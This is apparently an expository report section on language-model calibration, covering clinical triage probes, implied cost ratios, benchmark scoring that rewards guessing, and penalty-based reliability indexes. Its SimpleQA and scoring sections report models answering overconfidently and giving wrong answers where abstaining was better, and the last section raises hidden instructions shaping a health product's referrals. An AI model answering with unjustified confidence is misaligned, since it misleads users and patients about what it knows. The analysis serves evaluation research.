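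Some evidence from activations also suggests that the mistakes arise between reading a case and choosing an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, trained probes on three small open models to detect whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. While the models read the case, the probes' AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00, whether the models had to answer with a letter or in free text. It was lower when the models chose a letter. So the answer format did not seem to remove information about urgency while the models read the case. But each illness appeared in two descriptions, with and without test results, and the researchers held out only one description at a time, so the probes may have been detecting illnesses from their training data. Also, a probe that separates urgent from less urgent cases does not measure the probability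 the model assigns to an emergency.

### When the probabilities are wrong

An implied cost ratio takes the model's stated probabilities at face value, but Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on triage were poorly calibrated. The effect is easy to work out if the error is a simple one. Suppose a model's stated odds are k times the true odds, and its choices imply a ratio of R when set against its stated probabilities. It then refers patients whenever their true odds exceed 1 / (R × k), so it behaves like a well-calibrated model with a cost ratio of

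R × k

Agent B inflates the odds tenfold and acts above 0.5, so its R is 1 and its k is 10. Judged by the fit, it would seem to weigh the two errors equally, although it refers patients as if a miss were ten times as bad as the other error. A model with an implied ratio of 6 that understates the odds by a factor of three refers patients as if the ratio were 2. A model can therefore appear to give great weight to patients' safety because its probabilities are too low.

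Yamin and colleagues suggest a remedy in which a hospital chooses the cost ratio it wants, has experts review a sample of cases, and finds the threshold on the model's probabilities that gives the lowest total cost. If the hospital wants a ratio of 5 and the model overstates the odds fivefold, the best threshold is 0.5 rather than 0.167. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and its errors stay the same over time, but it does not correct the false probabilities.

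Measuring calibration here requires knowing which patients needed emergency care, but physicians accepted two answers for many of the cases. If they accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, a 50% probability that the patient needed emergency care seems fair. The larger analysis counts all such cases as emergencies, so by its measure 50% would be far too low.

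### Why tests of accuracy reward guessing

Tests of factual knowledge also provide evidence about how models weigh errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. They examined ten widely used tests and found only one that might give any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave little.

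They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. When it had a choice, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test's questions, but its accuracy on the whole test rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined. It had declined them because its threshold for answering was higher, not because it was generally underconfident.

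Guessing can also begin before anyone rewards it. Kalai and colleagues prove that learning to predict text produces false statements even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can make these errors without holding a false belief. If it gives all 365 dates an equal chance, it represents its ignorance accurately, but any date it generates will almost certainly be wrong.

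### Four models told the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues also gave SimpleQA to four leading models, first without mentioning scoring and then with the scoring rule in the prompt. Their rule gave partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of L points for a wrong answer. The first three columns below follow from their reported scores on the ordinary test. The last two give the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

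| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty not mentioned | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they were given the penalty, so they did respond to it. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

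A negative score means that the share of correct answers, among those the model gave, was below the break-even level of 75% for a penalty of 3 or 90% for a penalty of 9. A model with calibrated beliefs that answered only above those thresholds would score above zero, and with over 4,000 questions, bad luck is not a plausible explanation for a negative score. The models therefore behaved overconfidently. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or estimated them correctly but failed to apply the threshold. Kalai and colleagues did not ask the models for probabilities, so we can't tell which from their scores. Wang and colleagues did ask, and found that many models answered even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it.

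A second experiment suggests that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty that they did not fully use when answering once. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. With the penalty stated, this check improved every model's score at every penalty. For GPT-5 at a penalty of 1, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

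None of this shows what causes the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select models and training methods by their accuracy scores, which would favour guessing. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. The same scores could also result from preference training that discourages hedging, from the training algorithms that push probabilities to extremes, or from models failing to work out what a penalty of 9 requires.

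### Newer models on a test that penalises errors

Developers and testers have begun to use scores that penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's testing. The score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, works similarly. It runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer, and a score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Under both scores, a model should expect to gain from answering only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

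According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the index appeared in November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

A model can score better by knowing more, without becoming more willing to admit ignorance. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If every response counts as right, wrong or declined, its score of 46 means that it was wrong on 22% of questions and declined 10%. Had it guessed on that 10% and been wrong every time, it would still have scored 36, nearly three times the best score at the launch. Most of its lead over the earlier models therefore comes from knowing more.

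Whether a set of answers counts as overconfident depends on the penalty the tester chooses. About 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were right, above the 50% that the index requires. With a penalty of 3, the same responses would score about 2, and with a penalty of 9 they would score about −130. A model told of a higher penalty might decline to answer more often, so these scores do not predict how it would perform.

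Counting only errors can mislead as well. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it does not know. In one ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can score this low even if it knows very little, as long as it declines almost every question it cannot answer correctly.

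### Undisclosed training rewards

With enough cases and reliable correct answers to compare against, outsiders can measure how far a released model's stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies and estimate the threshold it applies to those probabilities. They can also test whether it responds to stated costs. They can do all this without knowing how the model was trained, but they need that knowledge to attribute a distortion to the penalties used in training, because a single released model provides no comparison with a copy trained under different penalties.

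Kalai and colleagues note that a December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. That ranking is consistent with any positive penalty for wrong answers, and so with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 100%. The behavior that training rewarded may also differ from what the guide describes.

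Comparing released models does not isolate the effect of penalties for wrong answers. GPT-5-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini and may have been trained with a heavier penalty, but the two models also differ in their data, training methods and instructions.

The inference is even weaker for ChatGPT Health. Nobody recorded the probability it assigned to each patient needing emergency care, so Yamin and colleagues had to compare its decisions with GPT-5-mini's probabilities. A high threshold for referral could have come from training, from hidden instructions to avoid alarming users, or from a preference for the middle of a four-level scale. OpenAI could test whether hidden instructions were responsible by running the same model on the same cases with and without them.
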